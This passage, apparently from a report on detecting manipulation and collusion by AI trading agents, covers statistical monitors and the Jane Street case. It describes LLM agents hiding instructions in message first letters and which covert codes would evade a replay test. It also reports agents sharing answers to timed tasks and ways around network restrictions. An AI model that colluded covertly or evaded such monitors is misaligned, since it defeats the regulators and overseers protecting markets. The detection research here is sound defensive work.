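Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, found the same contrast in simulated auctions. Tests on one bidder's record, with a nominal false-positive rate of 5 per cent, flagged a coordinating bidder only 2 per cent of the time, even after 20,000 rounds. Comparing pairs of bidders in the same data detected the coordination every time. Testing agents singly can still work when the conduct changes an agent's own record, as when an agent buys late every day to push a benchmark up.

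Agents may act alike because they react the same way to the same news, so a monitor should first predict each agent's action from public information and then correlate the prediction errors. Xu and colleagues did this with 20 language models from 19 developers. They gave each model three sets of instructions, which made 60 agents. The agents bid on the same artificial orders for 200 rounds at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is.

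At a temperature of 0.3, the unexplained parts of the bids had an average correlation of 0.053 (95 per cent interval 0.030 to 0.078) between agents that used the same model, and 0.0001 between agents that used different models. The strictest analysis, which used all six features of each order and allowed for interactions between them, produced these figures. An analysis that used only two features gave 0.110 and 0.023, so part of the correlations it found came from agents responding similarly to information it had left out.

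A correlation of 0.053 is too small to use as evidence against a particular pair, because a monitor would need about 3,200 rounds to distinguish it from zero at three standard errors. The correlation also varied between developers, from 0.17 to −0.05, and was indistinguishable from zero at temperatures of 0.6 and above. Many of the models were small or old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so current agents may behave differently.

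Xu and colleagues used bids on Ethereum to measure how much honest bidders resemble one another. Ethereum is a blockchain on which specialised firms called builders bid to have their block of transactions added next. The data covered 77,684 bids by 39 builders over 24 days. A screen with a 5 per cent false-positive rate has to set its threshold above the correlations of 95 per cent of innocent pairs. That threshold was 0.81 after the researchers removed pairs they knew belonged to one operator, and 0.50 after they also removed pairs that bid at nearly the same times. Both thresholds are at least 20 times what random error alone would require.

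More data did not help. Among 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, increasing the sample from 100 auctions to 3,000 lowered the correlation expected by chance from 0.15 to 0.03, but the observed threshold only fell from 0.91 to 0.89. The pairs did bid alike, so more data only made the estimate of their similarity more precise.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI agents. The builders in the data do not use language models to bid. The near-zero correlation between different models in the other experiment also suggests that a market of varied AI agents might have a much lower threshold. Some pairs that the researchers treated as honest may also have been colluding, which would have made the threshold too high.

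Much of the similarity came from operators that lawfully bid under several names. Ranking pairs of names by correlation put a pair with a shared operator above a pair without one about 95 per cent of the time, though the shared pairs came from only six operators. Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to separate conspiracies from shared ownership.

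They illustrate this with the Herfindahl index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of the bidders' shares. On one day, 40 bidding identities had an index of 0.0655, with shares based on how often each held the leading bid. Merging them into 23 operators raised the index to 0.2277, an increase of 247.5 per cent. The market was therefore as concentrated as one with between four and five equal bidders, rather than about 15. The number of operators could still be too high, because the operator labels covered only builders that had won at least one auction. Reliable agent identifiers would make the merging easier.

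### Replaying a message to a partner and an outsider

Agents that can send messages may coordinate through a private code. For example, the first letter of an ordinary remark about the market could be an instruction, which a monitor can't detect from the remark alone. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests the recipient's behaviour instead of the message.

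The market had three sellers and three buyers, all using the DeepSeek v4-flash model, and lasted ten hours. One seller sent another a short remark each hour. In the markets with a code, the recipient had private instructions to keep its asking price if the remark began with S and to lower it if the remark began with L. The test runs in four steps:

1. Take the recipient's logged prompt and collect several replies to the original message.
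2. Reword the message so that it keeps its meaning but loses its first letter, and collect replies again.
3. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that has the recipient's role and the public history but not its private instructions, memory or notes.
4. Measure how much the rewording changed each one's actions, and subtract the outsider's change from the recipient's.

The change is a number between 0 and 1. If the recipient keeps its price in all five replies to the original message but in only two of five after the rewording, the change is 0.6. Replies vary even when the prompt stays the same, so Denamganaï subtracts the difference between two sets of replies to the unchanged message.

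He ran ten markets in each of five conditions and replayed 40 hours from each of the first four. From the last condition, he replayed 40 hours in which the openly stated intention agreed with the code and 40 in which it did not. For comparison, a separate language model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

| Condition | Partner's change minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the message reader |
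|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that agree | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention that conflict | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

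The replay test separated the markets with a code from those without one, but the message reader did not. It flagged nearly every market with no collusion because the sellers talked openly about minimum prices. When given only the sender's messages, the message reader flagged none of the 50 markets.

Comparing against the outsider controls for rewordings that accidentally change a message's meaning. Such a change should affect both listeners, so the subtraction removes its effect. Denamganaï also checked that the outsider was not ignoring the messages. When the sender openly stated an intention, the outsider reacted slightly to what the sender said, but the difference between the two listeners stayed near zero.

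This was an easy case for the test because the agents did not invent the code, a script wrote the sender's remarks, and the recipient did not know that anyone might test it. A code based on the choice of subject, such as mentioning the weather to mean "hold", would survive the rewording, so the test would miss it. If two agents had learned a convention from their shared training, the outsider would know it too, and the difference would shrink.

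The test also found nothing when the sellers shared a reward and sent neutral messages. This condition most closely resembles agents pushing a benchmark together because they have similar exposures.

### Errors that look like findings

Records from one group of real agents show how easily a test for coordination can go wrong, although these agents were not moving a shared signal for an outside gain. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had used what Fortune (2026) called a largely dormant German-language programming wiki to exchange answers to timed research tasks and ways around their network restrictions. The investigators could read the posts but not the agents' internal reasoning. They used "collude" to mean cooperating to gain an advantage in a way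 the agents' developers did not intend.

In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) tested whether different agents edited the same page within 24 hours of each other more often than chance would predict. The permutation test shuffled the agents' names among the edits many times and counted how often the shuffled data looked as coordinated as the real data. The first attempt gave a *p*-value of about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination.

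The result was an artefact because Murtuza's program had already discarded every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, and shuffling could only turn some of them into pairs by the same agent. The real data were therefore bound to have the most pairs by different agents, which gave the lowest *p*-value possible with 2,000 shuffles, 1 in 2,001. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of pairs by different agents equalled the total.

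When he selected the pairs without looking at the names, 24,052 of 27,162, or 88.6 per cent, came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than chance would predict, because the agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on. The corrected result was therefore in the opposite direction from the false one.

He found three other kinds of error in his own analysis:

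- He had given each edit only the first label that fitted. A broad label for coordination absorbed most of the edits, and four rarer kinds of behaviour appeared never to have happened.
- Two files wrote the same page names differently, so none of the 5,217 recorded deletions matched a page. After he corrected the names, 3,969 did. He had also removed agents with few edits before looking for those that restored deleted pages, although many of the agents he was looking for had made only one or two.
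- Eight general pages, including the wiki's front page, attracted edits from almost everyone. Including them raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and made different agents appear to edit together more often.

A search for messages between agents at first failed in a similar way. Ordinary words such as "send" and "reply" matched only 33 edits. After Murtuza read samples and added the agents' own vocabulary, such as "relay" and "cohort", the search matched 4,320 edits, nearly a third of the total. A sample of 132 matches supported the new list.

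The agents' messages clearly show that they cooperated, but the corrected permutation test found mostly agents working alone. Both results can be true because the test measures how edits cluster in time, and many solitary editing sessions can outweigh real cooperation. Murtuza also cautions that such a test has limited power with 606 agents.

A monitor of a benchmark could repeat the circular error. Suppose it picks the 20 accounts that bought most on days when the benchmark closed high, then tests on those same days whether their buying correlates with high closes. The test will find a correlation even if nobody manipulated anything. The monitor needs to choose the accounts on one set of days and test them on another.

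### Two guilty agents among a thousand

Even without such errors, the rarity of manipulation makes it hard to test individual agents, just as it did for the daily screens. Suppose 1,000 agents trade in a market and two manipulate the benchmark. A monitor tests each agent with 80 per cent power and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, which is much better than most of the detectors described so far.

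| | Number | Expected to be flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty agents | 2 | 2 × 0.80 = 1.6 |
| Innocent agents | 998 | 998 × 0.01 = 10.0 |
| All agents | 1,000 | 11.6 |

On average, the monitor will flag about 12 agents, of which fewer than two are guilty. A flagged agent therefore has about a 14 per cent chance of being guilty. The flags are useful to an investigator, who now has about 12 agents to examine instead of 1,000, but they would be a poor basis for a fine. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.16 per cent for half of the flags to be right at the same power.

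A second test on the flagged agents can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same power and false-positive rate as the first, it would leave about 1.3 guilty agents and 0.1 innocent ones, so about 93 per cent of the remaining flags would be right. But the errors are often related. For example, an index fund's agent that buys heavily at the close for honest reasons may fail every test based on late buying. If half of the innocent agents that failed the first test also failed the second, only about 20 per cent of the remaining flags would be right.

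Comparing pairs makes the problem much worse, because 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs. A 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag about 5,000 innocent pairs to find one guilty pair. Even 20 matching coin tosses are weaker evidence than they seemed. If 1,000 agents tossed separate coins, the chance that at least one pair matched on all 20 days would be about 38 per cent. After 30 days, it would fall to about 1 in 2,000. That improvement depends on honest agents acting independently, which the Ethereum builders did not do.

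## Connecting a distortion to a gain elsewhere

An agent that overpays near the close may have made a mistake or may have meant to move the price. Its orders can look the same in both cases, but its exposure differs, because moving the price is profitable only if the agent has a stake elsewhere that gains more than the trades lose.

In the worked example, the agent loses 200,000 dollars by raising the benchmark 0.4 points. The push is profitable only if the firm earns more than 200,000 / 0.4 = 500,000 dollars per point elsewhere. Its contracts pay 1 million dollars a point, so it is. If they paid 100,000 dollars a point, the firm would recover only 40,000 dollars of its loss. A monitor should then suspect a mistake or look for contracts it has not found.

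Exposure data can also make a weak screen much more useful. The earlier screen flagged about 12 of 1,000 agents, fewer than two of them guilty. Suppose only one in ten of the innocent agents has an exposure large enough, and in the right direction, to profit from the distortion. Dropping the others would leave an average of 1.6 guilty agents and one innocent one, so about 62 per cent of the remaining flags would be right instead of 14 per cent. The improvement is smaller if agents that trade heavily at the close also tend to hold contracts. If half of the innocent agents flagged had such an exposure, only about 24 per cent of the remaining flags would be right.

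### The exposure test

The test has four steps:

1. **Measure what the trades cost.** The comparison is with careful execution of the same orders, not with zero. An agent that earned 50,000 dollars on a rising day, but would have earned 250,000 by spreading its orders out, paid 200,000 dollars for its late buying.
2. **Work out the net exposure.** The monitor adds up everything the principal gains or loses when the signal moves, including the effect on goods it buys or sells at the measured price. The gain from the distortion has to exceed the cost found in the first step.
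3. **Check the timing.** The trades should fall where they can affect the measurement, and the exposure should exist by the time the measurement ends. An agent that buys just as heavily on days when no contract settles probably has another reason.
4. **See whether the direction follows the exposure.** An agent that pushes the price up when its contracts gain from a rise should push it down when they gain from a fall.

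The second step protects hedgers such as the index arbitrageur described earlier, whose gains and losses cancel when the positions match. It also shows when a hedge is only partial. Suppose a firm's contracts gain 700 dollars for each dollar the price rises, and the firm has to buy 100 units of the goods at the settlement price. Each one-dollar rise makes the goods cost 100 dollars more, so the firm's net gain is 600 dollars.

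The fourth step is the most informative when the exposure changes sign often. Suppose a firm's contracts gain from a rise on ten settlement days and from a fall on ten others. An agent that always buys late will trade in the contracts' favour on ten of the 20 days, while one that follows the contracts will do so on nearly all of them. An agent that chose its direction by coin toss each day would match the contracts on 18 or more days only about once in 5,000 sets of 20 days. The monitor reads the direction from the agent's own orders, so daily noise in the benchmark does not affect the result.

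An honest speculator can also pass this step. A firm that expects a price to rise may buy both the goods and the contracts, then reverse both when its forecast changes. The cost helps distinguish a speculator from a manipulator, since a speculator wants to buy cheaply and has no reason to crowd its orders into the measurement window. The size of the push can also help. In the worked example, doubling the exposure doubles the most profitable push, but a speculator's orders need not follow its contracts so closely.

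When trading late adds no cost, the first step reveals nothing, so the monitor has to rely on the other three steps and needs more days to reach a reliable conclusion.

### Uneconomic trading

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has used similar reasoning against firms that trade gas and electricity. Its anti-manipulation rule, adopted in 2006, prohibits fraud, and a violation requires intent. FERC treats uneconomic trades as evidence of intent. These are trades that make little sense on their own but help a related position, such as a contract whose payout depends on the price they move. A loss on the trades strengthens the case, but FERC does not regard a profit as a complete defence.

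FERC's case against Barclays over electricity trading had all four parts of the test. FERC alleged that between 2006 and 2008 the bank's traders bought and sold next-day electricity in the western United States to move a daily price index. The bank also held swaps, contracts whose payments depended on that index. According to FERC, the traders pushed the index in whichever direction helped the swaps and accepted losses on the electricity. In 2013 FERC ordered Barclays to pay a penalty of 435 million dollars and give up 34.9 million in profits. Barclays contested the order in court and settled in 2017 for 105 million, so no court reached a final decision on whether the trades were manipulative.

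Calling a trade "uneconomic" always assumes something about what the trader was trying to do. A hedger accepts a loss on a hedge when the position it protects gains, so the hedge looks uneconomic to anyone who sees it alone. The second step of the test guards against this mistake by netting the two positions.

### LIBOR quotes and the banks' stakes

A bank that shaded its LIBOR submission risked being caught but gave up nothing else, so the first step of the test had little to measure and the bank's exposure mattered more. Snider and Youle, the economists who found LIBOR quotes bunching near the cut-off, argued in 2010 that banks had understated their rates to profit from interest-rate contracts as well as to look financially healthy.

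They pointed to the banks' own disclosures. In early 2009, Citigroup reported that an immediate fall of one percentage point in interest rates would raise its net interest revenue by about $1.9 billion, or about $19 million per basis point. A bank that lowered its own quote by one basis point could lower the dollar average by at most an eighth of a basis point, which on this estimate would be worth about $2.4 million. The estimate is rough because Citigroup's figure covered a fall in interest rates generally, including the rates it paid on its own borrowing, and not a fall in LIBOR alone.

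These disclosures explain why a bank might have wanted a lower rate, which the bunching alone could not, but they are a poor guide to what it wanted on any particular day. A bank reported them once a quarter for the whole company, while the Barclays traders in the Financial Services Authority's case asked for high or low submissions depending on positions that changed daily. Two desks at the same bank could even want opposite submissions. Testing whether the quotes changed direction with the exposure therefore requires the traders' daily positions for each currency and loan length.

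### The allegations against Jane Street

In an interim order of 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a US firm that trades with its own money, of carrying out a deliberate plan to move an index of bank shares and profit from options. Jane Street denies manipulation. The case concerns a trading firm, not an AI agent. The order appears in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

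The index, Bank Nifty, combined the prices of 12 banks' shares. Options on it expired weekly and paid out according to the average prices of those shares over the last half hour of trading. Far more money was traded in the options than in the shares. SEBI compares the two markets by converting each option into its cash equivalent, the amount of shares that would gain or lose as much in a small price move. By this measure, options trading on 17 January 2024 was 353 times trading in the shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while 4,675 traded shares in all three of the largest banks.

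That morning the index opened about 3 per cent down after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. SEBI's account of what followed, in crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), is this:

| Time | Bank shares and futures | Bank Nifty options, cash equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 4,370 | Added 32,115 of positions that gain from a fall |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 5,372 | Closed some positions and let others expire |
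| Result for the day | Lost 61.6 | Gained 734.9 |

In SEBI's theory, the firm gained from pushing the index up and then down. A higher index let it sell call options for more and buy puts for less. Once it held those positions, it gained from a lower index. As its exposure reversed during the day, the firm switched from buying shares to selling them. In most of the banks' shares, it accounted for between 15 and 25 per cent of all buying in the morning and of all selling later.

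The 61.6 crore loss was small compared with the 32,115 crore exposure. If that exposure had stayed constant, a fall of 0.19 per cent in the index, about 90 points, would have covered the loss. But the 735 crore options profit probably overstates what the manipulation earned, because some of the fall would have happened anyway, given the bad news from HDFC Bank. The test should count only the gain from the part of the fall that the firm caused.

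SEBI did not establish how large that part was. It did calculate a "price impact" by comparing the price of each Jane Street trade with the price of the trade just before it, then adding up the differences. For the morning's share purchases, this came to 49,048 index points upwards, against 49,194 points downwards for everyone else. The whole index stood near 47,000, so these totals cannot be estimates of how far the firm moved it. Suppose a share alternates between 101, when a buyer accepts the seller's price, and 100, when a seller accepts the buyer's. After 100 rounds, the buyers' total is 100 points up and the sellers' is 100 points down, although the price ends where it began. The totals do show that Jane Street was often willing to pay more to buy at once.

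### How SEBI found the pattern

SEBI's investigation began because of a lawsuit rather than a statistical screen. In April 2024, SEBI read press reports that Jane Street was suing another firm, Millennium, over an allegedly stolen strategy for trading Indian options. In July, it asked the exchange to examine Jane Street's trading. In December, after noticing unusual volatility on days when options expired, SEBI set up a team to look more closely.

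The team added up the firm's profits between January 2023 and March 2025 in each kind of instrument.

| Market segment | Profit or loss (crore rupees) |
|---|---|
| Index options | 43,289 |
| Options on single shares | 900 |
| Futures on single shares | −7,208 |
| Shares | −288 |
| Index futures | −191 |
| Total | 36,502 |

A firm would produce accounts like these if it manipulated an index at a loss to profit from options, but also if it earned its money in options and hedged them with futures. SEBI acknowledges in its order that trading profits alone do not indicate anything illegal. It later alleged unlawful gains of about 4,843 crore rupees, roughly a ninth of the profit on index options.

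SEBI then ranked the days by the firm's profit on Bank Nifty options and kept the top 30, of which 19 were expiry days. After examining those minute by minute, it chose 17 and added one from an earlier review. It found the pattern of 17 January on 15 of the 18 days. On those 15 days, the firm made 3,914 crore on Bank Nifty options and lost 199.7 crore on intraday trades in the banks' shares and futures.

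This way of choosing days weakens part of the evidence. The options pay best when the index moves in their favour, so a list of the most profitable days will contain many such moves even if the firm had no effect on prices. It will also contain losses on the shares if the firm held them as a partial hedge, since the hedge loses when the options gain. The selection does not explain the size of the trading, or why the firm bought and sold so much within hours. On 17 January, its trading in the banks' shares and in futures was about five times the previous day's. A fairer comparison would include expiry days when the options lost money, to see whether the firm traded shares in the same way and what it gained or lost.

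On the other three days, the firm traded mainly in the last hour. On 10 July 2024, it sold about 2,800 crore of shares and futures after 14:30. It also held options that would gain from a fall, with a cash equivalent of 44,154 crore by the close. The averaging period began halfway through that hour, so the earlier sales could help the options only if their effect on prices lasted.

The firm traded in the opposite direction on 15 May 2025, when it held options that would gain if a broader index, the Nifty, rose. Between 13:26 and 15:30, it bought 4,911 crore of futures on the index's shares and 2,505 crore of futures on the index itself. The exchange had warned the firm three months earlier to avoid large options positions and this kind of trading.

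The exposure test is designed to detect this change of sign. A fixed habit of selling at the close is unlikely to explain it. But SEBI chose these days because the trading looked suspicious, so nobody can calculate from them how often the two directions would have agreed by chance. A count over every expiry day would be much stronger evidence.

The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that SEBI has since accused two related Indian entities of a similar scheme. They allegedly used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options. They targeted smaller, less liquid shares, whose prices are generally cheaper to move.

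### The defence of index arbitrage

Jane Street describes its trading as conventional index arbitrage, Tiwari reports in *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*. The firm says it bought shares that were cheap compared with the options and sold the expensive options. In August 2024, it told SEBI that the trades served to "remove unwanted delta", meaning to reduce its exposure to index movements.

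Prices in SEBI's own order give this explanation some support. Buying a call and selling a put at the same strike commits a trader to buying the index at that strike, so the two option prices imply a level for the index:

implied index = strike + call price − put price

At the end of the first minute of trading on 17 January, a call with a strike of 47,000 cost 479.90 and the matching put cost 144.90. Together, these prices implied an index of 47,335, but the actual index was 46,814. Other strikes implied almost the same level. Jane Street bought the shares and sold the index through options, as an arbitrageur would. Within eight minutes, the gap had shrunk from 521 points to about 10.

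This also complicates SEBI's account of those minutes. SEBI emphasises that the index rose by more than 600 points between the open and 9:22 while Jane Street was buying, and says the rise misled options traders. But the options already implied a higher index than the one it reached, so the shares might have risen a good deal without Jane Street. And between the end of the first minute and 9:22, the price of the 47,000 call fell from 479.90 to 308.05, although the index rose by 363 points. Last-traded prices in a hectic opening can be seconds apart, so the size of the gap between the implied and actual index is uncertain. Still, traders following the index upwards should have been paying more for the calls, unless something else was pushing the price down, such as Jane Street's own selling of them.

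Arbitrage explains the proportions much less well. To lock in the gap, a firm would buy about as many shares as it sold through options. In those eight minutes, Jane Street bought 572 crore of shares and futures in the six largest banks and added 8,751 crore of options positions that gained from a fall. By late morning, its purchases covered about 14 per cent of the options positions it had added. A 1 per cent fall in the index would have earned roughly 321 crore on those options and cost 44 crore on the shares and futures. The firm was therefore betting heavily on a fall, and its purchases were at most a partial hedge.

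That could have an honest explanation. A firm that sees overpriced options may sell as many as it can, buy what shares the thinner market can supply, and accept the remaining risk. If so, it bet correctly that the options would fall to the index's level. But the gap had almost disappeared by 9:22, and the firm kept adding to its options position for more than two hours. In the afternoon, it sold about 1,000 crore more of shares and futures than it had bought in the morning. Unwinding the morning's hedge cannot explain that extra selling, although the firm may have been closing older positions or adjusting to ones that SEBI's figures do not separate.

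Jane Street also argues that the index did not follow its trades. Its lawyer, Darius Khambata, told the tribunal that the shares rose when the firm sold, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). Prices in some periods support this argument. SEBI describes a sharp fall in the index late on 10 July 2024, but Bank Nifty futures rose from 52,282.95 when the firm began selling them to 52,311.50 when it finished. On the morning of 17 January, ICICI Bank's shares fell from 994.20 to 987.75 while the firm bought nearly a quarter of the shares traded.

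A distortion is still possible despite these movements, since a large seller can hold back a price that is rising for other reasons. But SEBI cannot prove its case from the direction of the index alone, so it needs an estimate of the firm's influence.

### The 48 periods

Khambata cited two earlier reviews, one by the exchange in November 2024 and one by SEBI's own surveillance department the next month, and said that each had examined 53 periods of trading. The New Indian Express reports his argument that for 48 of them, the exchange could not establish that the firm's share trading had moved the index in a way that benefited its options, and that the surveillance department likewise found no evidence of manipulation in 48. These figures are the firm's account of the reviews, and the conclusion did not apply to the other five periods.

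Both reviews covered January 2023 to April 2024, while the interim order's main examination continued to March 2025. The reviews therefore included 17 January 2024 but not 10 July 2024 or the trading in May 2025.

The exchange and SEBI's later team also seem to have looked for different evidence in the data. As Khambata describes it, the exchange looked for an effect on the index that helped the options. SEBI's team gave more weight to the size of the trades, the quick reversal, the loss and the much larger options position. SEBI's team could therefore see a large purchase followed by an equally large sale as planned, even if the index had barely responded or had moved against the firm.

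Searching for price effects one period at a time can easily miss real ones. In the worked example, the benchmark still falls below its expected value on about 42 per cent of the days when the agent pushes it up. The simple screen described earlier flags about 7 per cent of manipulated days and 5 per cent of innocent ones. Over 53 periods, it would flag about four on average if all were manipulated and two or three if none were, so five flags would be unsurprising in either case.

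Jane Street's trades may have been large enough to have a clearer effect than that. The 48 clean periods would be substantial evidence in the firm's favour if the reviews used tests that would have caught most real distortions, but counsel's summary does not give the power of those tests.

The choice of periods matters too. SEBI's team looked for the firm's most profitable days, when successful manipulation would tend to occur. If the earlier reviews also covered many ordinary periods, they could have found nothing in most of them even if the firm had manipulated the market on a few days. SEBI would then have a case about those days, but not about the firm's trading in general. If the 48 periods include most of the trading that SEBI now calls manipulative, then two groups of officials disagreed about the same trades, and SEBI would have to explain what the earlier reviews missed.

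### The appeal over documents

Jane Street has asked India's Securities Appellate Tribunal to make SEBI hand over more records: the surveillance department's report, SEBI's correspondence with the exchange, and the complaint that the firm says led to the new team in December 2024. In this appeal, Jane Street is not asking the tribunal to decide whether the firm manipulated the market. On 7 October 2026 the tribunal asked SEBI to specify what it had shared beyond its legal obligations, according to Business Standard's *SAT seeks details of documents Sebi shared with Jane Street beyond duty* (2026).

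SEBI replies that it has already supplied more than 10 gigabytes of data, including everything it relied on. Tiwari reports that SEBI's lawyer argued Jane Street should explain its trades instead of questioning the investigation, and said SEBI would probably withdraw the interim order if the explanation was satisfactory. SEBI lifted its trading ban in July 2025, after the firm deposited the 4,843 crore rupees (about 503 million dollars at the October 2026 exchange rate). As of early October 2026, the firm had not resumed trading in India.

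The firm also wants order logs that show times, prices, quantities and the identity of the other party to each trade. Tiwari (2026), in *Jane Street appeal*, reports that SEBI replied that the identities are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion with those parties. They could still matter to SEBI's claim that the firm misled small investors, since they would show who bought the calls on the morning of 17 January. An analyst could use the times and prices to test the arbitrage defence directly, by calculating for each share purchase whether the options were overpriced at that moment and whether the firm kept buying after the gap had closed.

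On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its order on access to the records, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December. SEBI was still investigating, and the manipulation allegations remained undecided.

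## What cannot be known without the other system's data

SEBI could compare Jane Street's share trading with its options because it supervises both markets. A monitor with only one system's records cannot make that comparison. It can still pick out odd trades and estimate how far they moved the signal, but no analysis of those records can fully establish why the agent traded.

### Two agents with the same records

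Suppose two agents each buy 20 units in the closing window, and each raises the closing average by 0.4 points. One works for the firm in the worked example, whose contracts gain 1 million dollars for each point the average rises. The other works for a broker that has promised to sell a client 20 units at the closing average. The broker's agent buys in the window so that the price it pays stays close to the price the client will pay. The exchange's records contain the same orders, times and prices for both agents.

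Step by step, the general argument is:

1. The monitor sees only the signal and the actions in its own system.
2. Some innocent agent, with different beliefs, a hedge or poor execution, would produce the same records as the manipulator.
3. Only the exposure tells the two agents apart, and the exposure is in the other system.
4. So no test on the visible records can tell them apart.

The last step follows because a test is a rule that turns records into a yes or a no, so the same records always give the same answer. If the records vary by chance but guilty agents are as likely as innocent ones to produce any given set, any test will flag both kinds equally often, and its power will equal its false-positive rate. A more sophisticated model doesn't change this, because it is also a rule applied to the same records.

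When the two kinds of agent produce similar but not identical records, a test's power can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between their probabilities of producing a record in any given set. For a single day's benchmark in the worked example, with a push of 0.4 points and noise of 2, this distance is about 0.08, so no test of that number alone can flag manipulated days more than about 8 percentage points more often than innocent ones.

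Richard Glick, then a commissioner at FERC, the US energy regulator, wrote in *Commissioner Richard Glick Statement* (2019) that a transaction can seem benign in isolation but raise serious concerns once the regulator understands how the parties are related. He added that a regulator sometimes cannot learn of those relationships unless the traders cooperate.

### Innocent agents that keep losing money

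On a single day, many innocent agents could leave the same records as a manipulator. One may buy the goods before the market closes because it predicts good news overnight. Another may have a deadline at the close and no instruction to spread its orders out.

Over many days, some of these innocent explanations become much less likely. The extra buying costs $200,000 a day, or $4 million over 20 days. If an agent's forecasts keep failing, its principal will probably replace it, and a principal that checks its trading costs will correct a badly timed schedule. But even a long record doesn't rule out the broker, which can carry on indefinitely because its client pays the higher closing price.

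For example, suppose 52 of the 1,000 agents in a market regularly buy late at a loss. Two are manipulators, 10 have standing commitments like the broker's, and 40 have badly designed schedules. Each month, principals notice and correct half of the remaining bad schedules.

| Months of records | Bad schedules left | All late buyers left | Share that manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 52 | 4% |
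| 2 | 10 | 22 | 9% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 12.6 | 16% |
| No limit | 0 | 12 | 17% |

The records narrow 1,000 agents to about 12. But waiting beyond six months hardly helps, because the remaining innocent agents have a lasting reason to buy late. The ceiling of 17 per cent depends on how many such agents there are. In a market where nobody has commitments at the close, persistent losses would be strong evidence of manipulation.

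Bad schedules may also last longer than the table assumes. Some principals judge an agent by comparing the price it paid with the closing price. If the agent's buying raises the closing price, this comparison hides part of the cost from the principal. A manipulator can also give itself an innocent explanation by making a small but real promise to trade with a client at the closing price. The monitor would then have to find out whether the promise accounts for all the buying.

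The third premise is too strong because information other than the exposure could distinguish the agents, such as an agent's training reward or a message from its operator. A market's records don't contain those either, so the conclusion still holds if the premise refers to any information outside the visible records. Even knowing the exposure may not show whether it affected the agent's trading, since an agent can have an exposure and trade exactly as it would without it.

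### The cost of not knowing the direction

Missing data can also make it much harder to see that anyone is distorting the signal. Suppose the firm's contracts change daily, so that it gains from a rise in the benchmark on a random half of the days and from a fall on the rest. The agent adds 0.4 points on the days when the firm gains from a rise and subtracts 0.4 on the others.

A monitor with access to the contracts can reverse the sign of the benchmark's deviation on days when the firm gains from a fall. Every push then counts as +0.4, and the average is three standard errors from zero after 225 days, as it is with a constant push.

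A monitor that doesn't know the contracts has to take the deviations as they come. The average push is

½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.4) = 0

so averaging will never reveal it. The pushes do spread the benchmark's values slightly further apart. Each one is 0.4 points from their average of zero, so they add 0.4² = 0.16 to the daily variance, which rises from 4 to 4.16.

To detect that increase, the monitor has to estimate the variance precisely. If the noise follows a bell curve, an estimate from *n* days has a standard error of about 4 × √(2/*n*). The increase of 0.16 equals three standard errors when

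3 × 4 × √(2/*n*) = 0.16

*n* = 2 × (12 / 0.16)² = 2 × 75² = 11,250 days

At 250 trading days a year, that is 45 years. The firm would net 2.25 billion dollars in that time.

Not knowing the direction multiplies the wait by 2*σ*²/*d*², where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise and *d* is the size of the push. Here the factor is 2 × 4 / 0.16 = 50. If the agent halves its push to 0.2 points, the wait becomes four times as long for a monitor that knows the direction and 16 times as long, or 180,000 days, for one that doesn't. With the clean reference described earlier, the factor is only 5.

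Even 11,250 days is too low, because the calculation assumes that the monitor knows the normal variance exactly and that it never changes. The pushes raise the standard deviation by only 2 per cent, from 2 to about 2.04, and a slightly more volatile market would have the same effect. Extreme days, which are more common in real markets than under a bell curve, also make the variance harder to estimate. If the noise had a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 6 instead of the bell curve's 3, the wait would rise to about 28,000 days.

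If the normal variance were unknown, a monitor would have to look for a change in the shape of the distribution. Mixing days when the signal is pushed up with days when it is pushed down flattens the bell curve very slightly. Detecting this from the kurtosis at the same threshold would take about 25 million days.

Imperfect information about the contracts can still save a lot of time. If the monitor guesses the direction correctly on a share *q* of the days, the average push it measures is (2*q* − 1) × 0.4 points, and the wait is 225/(2*q* − 1)² days.

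| Days on which the monitor guesses the direction correctly | Days needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 225 |
| 90% | 352 |
| 75% | 900 |
| 60% | 5,625 |
| 50% | Never |

Below about 57 per cent, the monitor would do better to ignore its guesses and test the variance.

These figures are for a monitor that has only the signal. A monitor that also has the agent's orders can read the direction from them, and could show after about 225 days that the benchmark moves with those orders. But the broker's orders would move the benchmark too. With the contract records as well, the monitor could run the exposure test, which might need as few as 20 settlement days. Without those records, even decades of orders would not show whether the agent was manipulating the benchmark or keeping a promise to a client.

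### Electricity traders and their connections

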